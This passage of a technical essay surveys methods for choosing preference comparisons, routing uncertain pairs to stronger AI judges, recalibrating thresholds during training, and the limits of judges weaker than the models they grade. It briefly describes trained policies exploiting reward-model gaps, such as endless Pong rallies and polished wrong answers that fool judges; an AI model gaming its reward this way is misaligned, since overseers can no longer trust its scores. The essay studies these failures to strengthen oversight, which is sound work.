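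Spreading the comparisons over the run mattered a lot. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy exploited what was missing. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies. Early comparisons couldn't correct this because the early policy wasn't good enough to produce such rallies.

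### Savings with simulated people

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind later applied the idea to language models, with a simulator in place of people. The small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and an algorithm picked two to compare. The simulator was a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preference data. It chose between the two answers at random, with probabilities based on their rewards.

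The team compared several ways to pick the two answers. The standard way is to pick them at random. "Infomax" picks the pair with the highest variance across an ensemble of ten reward models, much like Christiano and colleagues' rule. "Double Thompson sampling" draws one ensemble member at random and picks the answer it scores highest, then keeps drawing members until one scores a different answer highest. Both answers therefore have some chance of being the best.

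Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the quality that random pairs gave after 30,000. Infomax did well early on but later fell far behind. The team suggests that Infomax kept selecting answers with uncertain rewards for comparison, even when those answers were clearly not going to be the best. This may also be why choosing by variance hurt performance on some of the 2017 tasks.

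This experiment did not train a policy. To measure progress, the team had Gemini Nano write 100 new answers and kept the one with the highest reward. The answers always came from the same model, so the experiment avoided the main difficulty of training.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters as the policy. For each prompt, the current policy generated 16 answers, and the researchers chose the pair for which an ensemble of 100 small networks had the highest variance in predicted preference. They updated both the policy and the reward model after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000.

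This is the infomax rule that had fallen behind in 2024. Asghari and colleagues report no comparison with double Thompson sampling. The rule may have done better here because the 16 answers came from a policy that was improving, so fewer of them were obviously bad.

The tenfold saving comes partly from the choice of pairs and partly from updating the policy as the comparisons came in. The ordinary method collected all its comparisons on answers from the untrained policy. Asghari and colleagues report large gains from each change. They also had to add a small positive constant to every training signal, because without it the policy got much worse after some number of updates.

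The paper also projects a 1,000-fold reduction in the number of comparisons needed, with a million achieving what would otherwise take a billion. I put little weight on this projection because it extrapolates from a curve with two fitted parameters, and a billion is 5,000 times the largest number of comparisons in the experiment.

All the feedback again came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the same simulator measured the final win rates. If the simulator has a quirk that people don't share, the policy could learn it and raise its win rate. The saving might carry over to feedback from people, but this experiment didn't test that.

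None of these methods reduces the human share of judgments the way a threshold does. In both DeepMind experiments, the simulator judged exactly one comparison per prompt, and the reward model's uncertainty only determined which two answers to compare. The labels were more informative, but the reward model never replaced the simulator on any prompt.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

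*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest equivalent of a cascade inside a training run. When the reward model was unsure, it got help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it gives a verdict, rather than from a person. Both the policy and the reward model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the models in the study are now old.

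Their reward model compares two answers directly and estimates the difference in reward between them. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no preference, so two models that score answers one at a time can give very different rewards and still agree completely about which answers are better. In an ensemble, the gap between their rewards could be mistaken for uncertainty, and estimating the difference directly avoids this.

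The reward model has the distance-measuring last layer described above. It computes

u = √(1 + λ × φᵀΣφ)

where φ holds the features of the pair, Σ comes from the training pairs, and λ is a scaling factor set to 10. The term φᵀΣφ is small when the training data contained many similar pairs, so u is then close to 1. The routing rule for answers i and j is

d_ij = the reward model's estimate, if u is at or below the threshold

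d_ij = the judge's verdict, if u is above the threshold

The judge's verdict counts as +2 if it prefers answer i, −2 if it prefers j, and 0 for a tie. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 2 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.88.

The policy writes four answers to each prompt, which makes six pairs. Each answer's training signal, called its advantage, is its average difference from the other three:

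A_i = ⅓ × Σ d_ij

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the fluent summary that omits the fact that the landlord kept the deposit is one of four, and the reward model rates it above the others by 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Its advantage is the average of these, 1.0. If the last pair's uncertainty is 1.4 and the threshold is 1.35, the pair goes to the judge. The judge prefers the other summary because it mentions the deposit, which changes the 1.5 to −2 and the advantage to −0.17. Training now makes the fluent summary slightly less likely instead of much more likely.

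The verdict affects only that update, because the reward model doesn't learn from it. If the policy generates a similar pair later, the same correction requires another verdict. Xu and colleagues describe feeding the verdicts back into the reward model as a natural extension.

### Accuracy at the same number of calls

Before training any policy, Xu and colleagues tested the router on two benchmarks. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge.

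| Benchmark | Pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

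Choosing pairs by uncertainty worked clearly better than choosing them at random. On RewardBench, sending 42.5% of the pairs to the judge gave 86% of the improvement it could offer when the pairs were chosen by uncertainty, compared with 36% when they were chosen at random.

The judge spends longer on uncertain pairs, though, so equal numbers of calls don't take equal time. On RewardBench, sending it the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds, about as long as sending a random 42.5%. In that time, choosing pairs by uncertainty gave 90.6% accuracy and choosing them at random gave 89.1%. The advantage was 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 at equal numbers of calls.

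The router also missed many errors on the hard pairs in RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer. The reward model alone was right on only 44.9% of these pairs, while the judge alone was right on 78.9%. When the router sent 44.1% of all pairs to the judge, accuracy on the hard ones was 65.3%. So on at least 13.6% of the hard pairs, the reward model was wrong and the judge would have been right, but the uncertainty was too low to trigger a call. A policy can exploit such errors by writing in a style that the reward model scores highly.

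### Effects on the trained policy

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on 19,456 prompts, with about 117,000 pairs in each run. Other language models judged the finished policies on three benchmarks. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure win rates against older GPT-4 models, and AlpacaEval adjusts its win rates for length. MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Training | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
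|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model alone | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Most uncertain pairs sent | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs sent | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
| | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

Routing by uncertainty beat random routing in eight of the nine comparisons, but the differences are small. On Arena-Hard, the best policy's confidence interval (27.6% to 31.7%) overlaps the interval for the reward model alone (26.2% to 29.7%). These intervals also leave out the variation between training runs, and the paper reports only one policy per setting.

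The random runs suggest how large that variation could be. On Arena-Hard, sending a random 6.4% of pairs to a much better judge lowered the win rate by 1.6 points compared with using no judge, though it should have helped a little. Either the judge's verdicts did harm, perhaps because a fixed ±2 is out of scale with the reward model's estimates, or the drop is noise. If it is noise, it is about as large as the 1.7-point gain from the best router.

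The judge also never decided every pair in any run, so the most that its help could have achieved is unknown. The benchmark results are solid evidence that uncertainty can be used to find the reward model's mistakes, but the evidence that fixing them produces a better policy is much weaker.

### Could people answer in time?

Sending pairs to a judge adds little delay. In Xu and colleagues' runs, each batch had 1,536 pairs, of which roughly 90 to 280 went to the judge, DeepSeek-R1. The service allowed 200 requests a minute, and most of a batch's requests could run in parallel.

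Xu and colleagues suggest that the router could also send pairs to human annotators. If each comparison took a person two minutes, the 21,363 verdicts in the run with the most calls would take about 710 hours. With 20 reviewers on duty, each batch would wait almost half an hour, and the 76 batches would add about 35 hours to the run. A large company could afford that, but it would have to keep the reviewers on call and leave the processors idle during each wait.

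Training can instead continue while people work, but then each human verdict arrives after the policy has changed. Under Xu and colleagues' rule, a late verdict is nearly useless because the update it was meant for is over. In the 2017 design, a late label still improves the reward model, which will score all of the policy's later outputs. Human help is therefore better used to train the reward model than to replace its individual verdicts.

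Even then, label requests need careful timing. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the robot comparisons before training began, then requested them less often as training went on, with the rate halved after 2 million frames. For the Atari games, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, to keep up with the changing policy. But contractors worked at an uneven pace, and the team suspects this left too many labels on narrow stretches of play. One robot's progress was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual schedule.

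A brief search found no 2026 run in which people answered a language model's queries during training. In its reinforcement learning stage, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, takes every reward from an existing open reward model and collects no new human labels. The team monitors rewards on a separate set of prompts, which can show whether the gains carry over to new prompts but not whether people agree with the scores.

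Research on asking for help during training continues. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) builds selective labelling into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, covers methods that choose both which comparison to ask about and which annotator to ask, since annotators differ in reliability.

Collecting labels before training avoids the delay. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that uncertainty-guided selection can match ordinary preference datasets with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. But those labels are for answers written before training, and the endless Pong rallies show what can go wrong when a reward model learns only from such labels.

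### Why a threshold expires during training

A team could use the binomial bound to set the routing threshold so that the reward model's accepted verdicts disagree with people at most 10% of the time. But every update changes the policy, so the new pairs no longer come from the same population as the calibration set, and the bound no longer guarantees that rate. Xu and colleagues picked their thresholds by trying several values, so their runs never had this guarantee.

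Training pushes the workload towards the reward model's weak spots, whereas in ordinary use a workload may drift towards a judge's weak spots by chance. Suppose the reward model is wrong on half of the accepted pairs that contain a padded answer and on 4% of the others. At calibration, padded answers appear in 2% of accepted pairs, so the error rate on accepted pairs is 4.9%. If each update raises the odds of a padded answer by 5%, the share reaches 28% after 60 updates and the error rate rises to about 17%. Over the same updates, the average reward goes up and the threshold stays the same.

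Distance-based uncertainty may rise as padded answers become more extreme, which would send more pairs to the judge. But an uncertainty threshold only helps if uncertainty rises with errors, and on RM-Bench's hard pairs it often didn't.

Researchers in control theory have studied the same problem with robots and other machines. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated under one policy is valid only for that policy. It then adds a safety margin for the next policy, based on a limit to how far the scores can shift between the two. Engineers may be able to work out such a limit for a small change to a robot's controller, but there is no obvious way to do so for a language model, where a small change in the weights can change the whole style of an answer.

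Another option is to reweight the calibration set, giving more weight to answers that the new policy is more likely to write. Each answer's weight is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These weights become extreme for long texts. If the new policy gives each word of a 200-word answer 2% more probability, the answer's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52. A few such answers can dominate the set, which then holds far less information than its size suggests. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) acknowledges that the difficulty of computing such quantities has held these methods back in practice.

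The theory also has gaps. During training, each policy depends on the data that earlier policies produced, so the samples aren't exchangeable. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) points out that the guarantee in *Conformal Policy Control* requires exact weights. That guarantee, like SCOPE's, holds only on average over calibration sets.

The most practical remedy is to recalibrate with fresh human labels during training. At a 10% target, recalibrating ten times takes at least 440 labels in all, as many as calibrating ten separate groups. Each recalibration is valid only for the policy at that moment and becomes less reliable from the next update onward.

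These labels have to come from a random sample of the pairs that the reward model judges without asking for help. If a policy learned to exploit the reward model's confident mistakes, the labels collected when the model is unsure would contain no evidence of it.

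## Evidence on judges weaker than the models they grade

A team may keep the same judge for a year while the models it grades improve every few months. Eventually those models may get things right that the judge gets wrong, and the team needs to notice when that happens. A judge that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold seems to provide this warning without extra work. If its confidence falls on answers it can't assess, it will abstain more often, so a rising abstention rate would show that the models have surpassed its ability to grade them.

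Abstaining or escalating only works if a judge's confidence falls on questions it can't answer correctly, and nothing guarantees that. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 two-choice questions without abstaining, by answering each one itself and marking a model's answer right if the two match. The judge answers 800 correctly. The first model it grades gets those 800 right, plus 100 that the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks those 100 wrong. Both get the last 100 wrong, so the judge marks the model right on them. The measured score is 90%, which happens to match the true score. A better model then gets the same questions right, plus 50 of the last 100. Its true score is 95%, but the judge marks those 50 answers wrong too, and the measured score falls to 85%.

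The judge's confidence in its own answers doesn't depend on which model it is grading, so it abstains on the same questions for both models. Its abstention rate therefore doesn't indicate when it is grading a model stronger than itself.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when models know everything a judge of this kind knows, and more, the judge always ranks them in reverse order. Real models do not meet this condition exactly. When they used Llama 3 70B to grade the ten best models on a 2024 leaderboard for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the ranking was badly out of order but not reversed. Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions.

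### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues calculated that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. This limit applies when a team uses a random sample of human labels to correct the judge's average score, as in the win-rate estimates described earlier.

Let b be the share of items that the graded model gets right, a the share on which the judge's mark matches the true one, and ρ the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. The theorem is

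if 0.5 ≤ a ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

The judge saves at most a ρ² share of the human labels, so each label still collected is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, or two when ρ² is 0.5. This limit holds even if the judge marks an unlimited number of items, and no other unbiased way of combining the judge's marks with the human labels does better.

An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 items correctly, and the judge also grades 900 of the answers correctly. In the most favourable case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 correct ones. The 800 answers it passes are then all correct, but each of the 200 it rejects is as likely to be correct as wrong.

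The number of human labels needed depends on the variance, which is p(1 − p) for an item that is right with probability p. Without the judge, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per item. With the judge, only the fifth of items that the judge failed contributes, so the variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Each human label used with the judge therefore gives as much information as 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 labels without it. To estimate the model's score to within three percentage points with 95% confidence, the team needs about 384 random labels without the judge and 213 with it.

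More generally, if the model and the judge each err on a share w of the items, this kind of judge fails 2w of the answers, half of them wrongly. Its verdicts reduce the variance from w(1 − w) to 2w × 0.25, a factor of 2(1 − w). As the model and the judge improve, the factor approaches two without reaching it, because half of the answers the judge fails are still correct.

Most judges do worse than this. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier applications they review, the same correction rarely raised the value of a label by more than 50%. They prove that the factor cannot exceed 1.125, a saving of at most 11%, when the judge's knowledge is a subset of the model's, as in the two-choice example.

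The proof makes several assumptions:

- The team wants an average of right-or-wrong marks, such as a model's accuracy. It isn't trying to rely on individual verdicts.
- People label a random sample, and the estimate is unbiased and ignores the content of the items.
- The judge is no more accurate at judging than the model is at its task.

The last assumption fails when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it grades, the limit is four instead of two.

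The theorem can also fail to apply to win rates. If a new model wins half of its comparisons, b is 0.5, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that. Even then, if the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is 2a − 1, so it must agree with people on more than 85% of pairs to save more than half of the labels.

### Does selective use of the judge escape the limit?

Dorner and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the judge gives confidence scores between 0 and 1 instead of right-or-wrong marks, though only for the standard way of correcting the average. When they replaced Llama 3.1 405B's answers with its probabilities, the factor rose for every model it graded. But it stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which is stronger than the judge, and even for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, which are slightly weaker.

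Choosing which items people label can avoid the limit, because the proof assumes a random sample. The table compares three invented judges grading a model that is right 90% of the time, with the same target of three percentage points. In the last column, the team gives more labels to whichever group of answers, passed or failed, is more uncertain for its size.

| Judge | Human labels, random sample | Human labels, targeted |
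|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | |
| Catches every wrong answer, but also rejects 100 right ones in 1,000 | 213 | 43 |
| Errs on 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones | 234 | 138 |
| Knows 800 answers in 1,000 and shares all the model's errors | 379 | 341 |

The first two judges are only as accurate as the model, but with targeting both exceed the factor-of-two limit. The figure of 43 is unrealistic because the team would have to know in advance that the 800 passed answers contain no errors. The last judge gains little from targeting because it passes every wrong answer. Targeting therefore exceeds the limit only if the answers the judge flags are the wrong ones, and the abstention rate is a useful warning under much the same condition.

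Dorner and colleagues point out that leaving out the items on which the judge abstains can bias the average. If the judge abstains mainly on a new model's most advanced answers, dropping them removes the model's advantage from the result.

The guarantees on accepted verdicts still hold for a weak judge if the team recalibrates the threshold on fresh human labels of the new model's answers. The abstention rate at a fixed threshold changes only if the judge's confidence changes, while the rate at a recalibrated threshold also rises when confident verdicts start to be wrong. The recalibrated rate is therefore a much better warning, but the team has to pay for the labels.

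### Escalation on easy and hard workloads

The best evidence for the warning comes from Li and colleagues' tests of JEV. At the same confidence threshold of 0.9, JEV escalated 25% of RewardBench pairs and 65% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. JEV's confidence also fell roughly where a stronger judge, GPT-6, began to do better. On the 4,850 benchmark items, GPT-6 was no more accurate than JEV where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 (94.4% against 94.7%), but seven percentage points more accurate on the rest. Where JEV's confidence was below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 items that JEV got wrong.

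These figures compare different workloads at one time. A direct test would use the same judge, prompt and threshold to grade answers from successive generations of models. Li and colleagues' closest data come from JudgeBench, which has one set of answer pairs written by GPT-4o and another by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models date from 2024, so the two sets differ more in author than in generation. The table also includes two other hard workloads, and all its results use a threshold of 0.9.

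| Pairs | JEV right | JEV escalated |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o's answers | 81.3% | 64.8% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 78.2% | 58.5% |
| RM-Bench, wrong answer more elaborate | 76.6% | 52% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers | 70.9% | 62.9% |

JEV was ten points less accurate on pairs of Claude's answers than on pairs of GPT-4o's, yet it escalated a slightly smaller share of them. The samples are small (270 and 170 pairs), so its true escalation rate could still be up to about seven points higher on Claude's pairs. GPT-6, the stronger judge, scored 94.7% on Claude's pairs and 93.0% on GPT-4o's, so JEV was further behind it on Claude's pairs.

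In the other two rows, JEV was also less accurate than on GPT-4o's answers but escalated less often. The escalation rate easily distinguishes RewardBench from these four workloads, but it doesn't indicate which of the four JEV judges least accurately.

The extra errors on Claude's answers did show up among the pairs JEV escalated. Li and colleagues' totals imply that JEV was wrong on about 26% of the escalated pairs from GPT-4o's set and at least 36% of those from Claude's. A team running the cascade could probably have noticed this without any labels, because GPT-6 would have overturned more of JEV's verdicts. The overturn rate is therefore worth recording alongside the escalation rate, but it covers only escalated items and requires a fallback that the new models haven't also surpassed.

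### Near-chance verdicts at high confidence

The strongest evidence against the warning comes from 200 general chat responses in HaluEval. Li and colleagues asked three judges whether each response contained a hallucination, without giving them any reference text. They balanced the sample between responses that humans had already labeled as containing a hallucination and responses labeled as free of one, so guessing would match about half the labels.

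| Judge | Agreement with labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 0.91 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 |

With 200 items, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so none of the three is clearly better than guessing. On these same responses, JEV's confidence had an AUROC of 0.498. The study's Brier score adds up the squared errors for both labels, so lower is better and a judge that always answers 50–50 scores 0.5. JEV scored 0.821 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.818, so both would have done much better by answering 50–50 every time.

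With a threshold of 0.9 carried over from another workload, a team would probably have accepted most of these verdicts. With a threshold calibrated on the responses themselves for a 10% target, it would have accepted almost none.

The three judges did better on summaries shown with their source documents than on chat responses, which had no reference to check against. Each judge agreed with 69% to 70% of the labels on 400 summaries. The summaries also differ from the chat responses in content and in where their labels came from, so the missing reference may not explain the whole gap.

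Bad labels might explain some of it. If the labels were close to random, even a perfect judge would agree with only about half of them, and its confidence would be justified. The human audit that found many wrong labels among HaluEval's short answers didn't cover the chat responses, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

The result also doesn't come from a weak judge grading a stronger model, since GPT-5.4 is far more capable than any model that could have written HaluEval's responses in 2023. The judges had no way to check the claims. A judge weaker than the model it grades is in a similar position when that model states a fact the judge doesn't know or gives a proof it can't follow, and this experiment shows that a judge's confidence needn't fall when it can't check a claim.

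Style can have a similar effect. The RM-Bench results showed that an elaborate wrong answer can leave JEV confident in the wrong verdict. If newer models write more polished wrong answers, a judge like JEV could accept more of them without abstaining more often.

### Other reasons for a rising abstention rate

A judge may abstain or escalate more often only because the answers it compares have become closer in quality. If a company compares each version of its model with the previous one, and the versions differ less and less, even an excellent judge should give each answer a probability near 0.5 of being better. People would also find it hard to choose between those answers.

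Users may also have started sending vaguer prompts. A request to "make this shorter" that doesn't say what to keep has no single best answer, so competent people will choose differently and a well-calibrated judge will be unsure.

Changing the number of candidate answers can greatly affect how often a judge escalates. Li and colleagues gave JEV 100 prompts with four candidate answers each instead of two. A threshold of 0.9 escalated 71% of them, but a threshold of 0.5 matched GPT-6's accuracy while escalating only 20%, so most of the escalations at 0.9 were unnecessary. With four candidates, the same amount of doubt can produce a lower top probability. A team that moved from two candidates to four and kept its old threshold would see abstentions jump, even with the same judge and models.

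These causes can also cancel out. Closer answers raise the rate and more polished mistakes can lower it, so a flat rate isn't reassuring either.

### Control items and audits

A team can separate these causes with two sets of control items, whose correct verdicts it already knows. The first set never changes, and the team runs it through the judge at every evaluation, in the current format. An unchanged judge should give nearly the same verdicts and confidence each time, so a shift means that the judge, the prompt or the format has changed. This frozen set can't show whether the judge has become too weak to grade new models, because it contains none of their answers. To check that, the team needs a fresh set built from the latest model's answers.

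The fresh controls also have to be hard enough. Li and colleagues included 172 easy ones, with 108 replies to school mathematics problems and 64 short claims to check against evidence. Fourteen of the 15 language-model judges got every one right, and the other judge's only misses were invalid outputs. The same 15 judges scored between 64.0% and 93.1% on JudgeBench. Easy controls can reveal a broken pipeline, but a judge weaker than the models it grades would still get them all right.

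Items of middling difficulty best show the difference between a weaker judge and a stronger one. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 13 other judges got each benchmark item wrong. On the 3,286 items that all 13 got right, JEV scored 99.8% and GPT-6 scored 99.7%. JEV trailed GPT-6 by 13 percentage points on items that three to five of the 13 got wrong, and by 15 on items that six to nine got wrong. On the 311 items that at least ten got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 both scored 9.6%, but many of those items have doubtful labels. A team can pick its controls the same way, by running several judges and keeping items that some of them get wrong.

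For mathematics and code, fresh controls are easy to make. The team samples several answers from the new model, runs an automatic checker and pairs a right answer with a wrong one, much as PPE does. Other subjects need someone who can establish the right answer. *No Free Labels*, a paper on the limits of judges without human grounding, comes with data in the required form. The data include business questions, such as how companies report their ownership of other companies, with answers from models including GPT-4o and a correctness label for each answer.

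Many workloads, such as creative writing or personal advice, have few items with known answers. For these workloads, the team can audit the judge by having people label a random sample of accepted verdicts. Suppose 5% of accepted verdicts were wrong at calibration and 15% are wrong now. If the team audits 100 accepted verdicts and investigates whenever ten or more are wrong, it will catch the change 94% of the time. If the error rate is still 5%, it will raise a false alarm only 3% of the time.

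The table sets out what each cause should do to these checks. The entries follow from how the checks work and aren't measurements.

| Cause | Frozen controls | Fresh controls | Audit of accepted verdicts | Two reviewers on escalated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgrown judge, confidence falls | Same | More errors, mostly at low confidence | Same | Agree with each other, often against the judge |
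| Outgrown judge, confidence stays high | Same | More errors, many at high confidence | More errors | Same |
| Answers closer in quality | Same | Same | Same | Often call a tie |
| More ambiguous prompts | Same | Same | Same | Often pick different winners |
| Changed format | Confidence shifts | Confidence shifts | May change | Agree with each other, usually with the judge |

Real cases will often mix several rows. The second row matters most, because in that case the abstention rate may not change at all.

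Audits have the same weakness as the judge when the graded models are more capable than the auditors. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to any cheap source of labels, including crowd workers. If the crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the graded model, the crowd's labels are worth little compared with true ones. An auditor who can't follow a new model's proof may approve the judge's wrong verdicts, and the audit would then understate the judge's error rate. For such material, the team needs specialists or tasks that a program can check.
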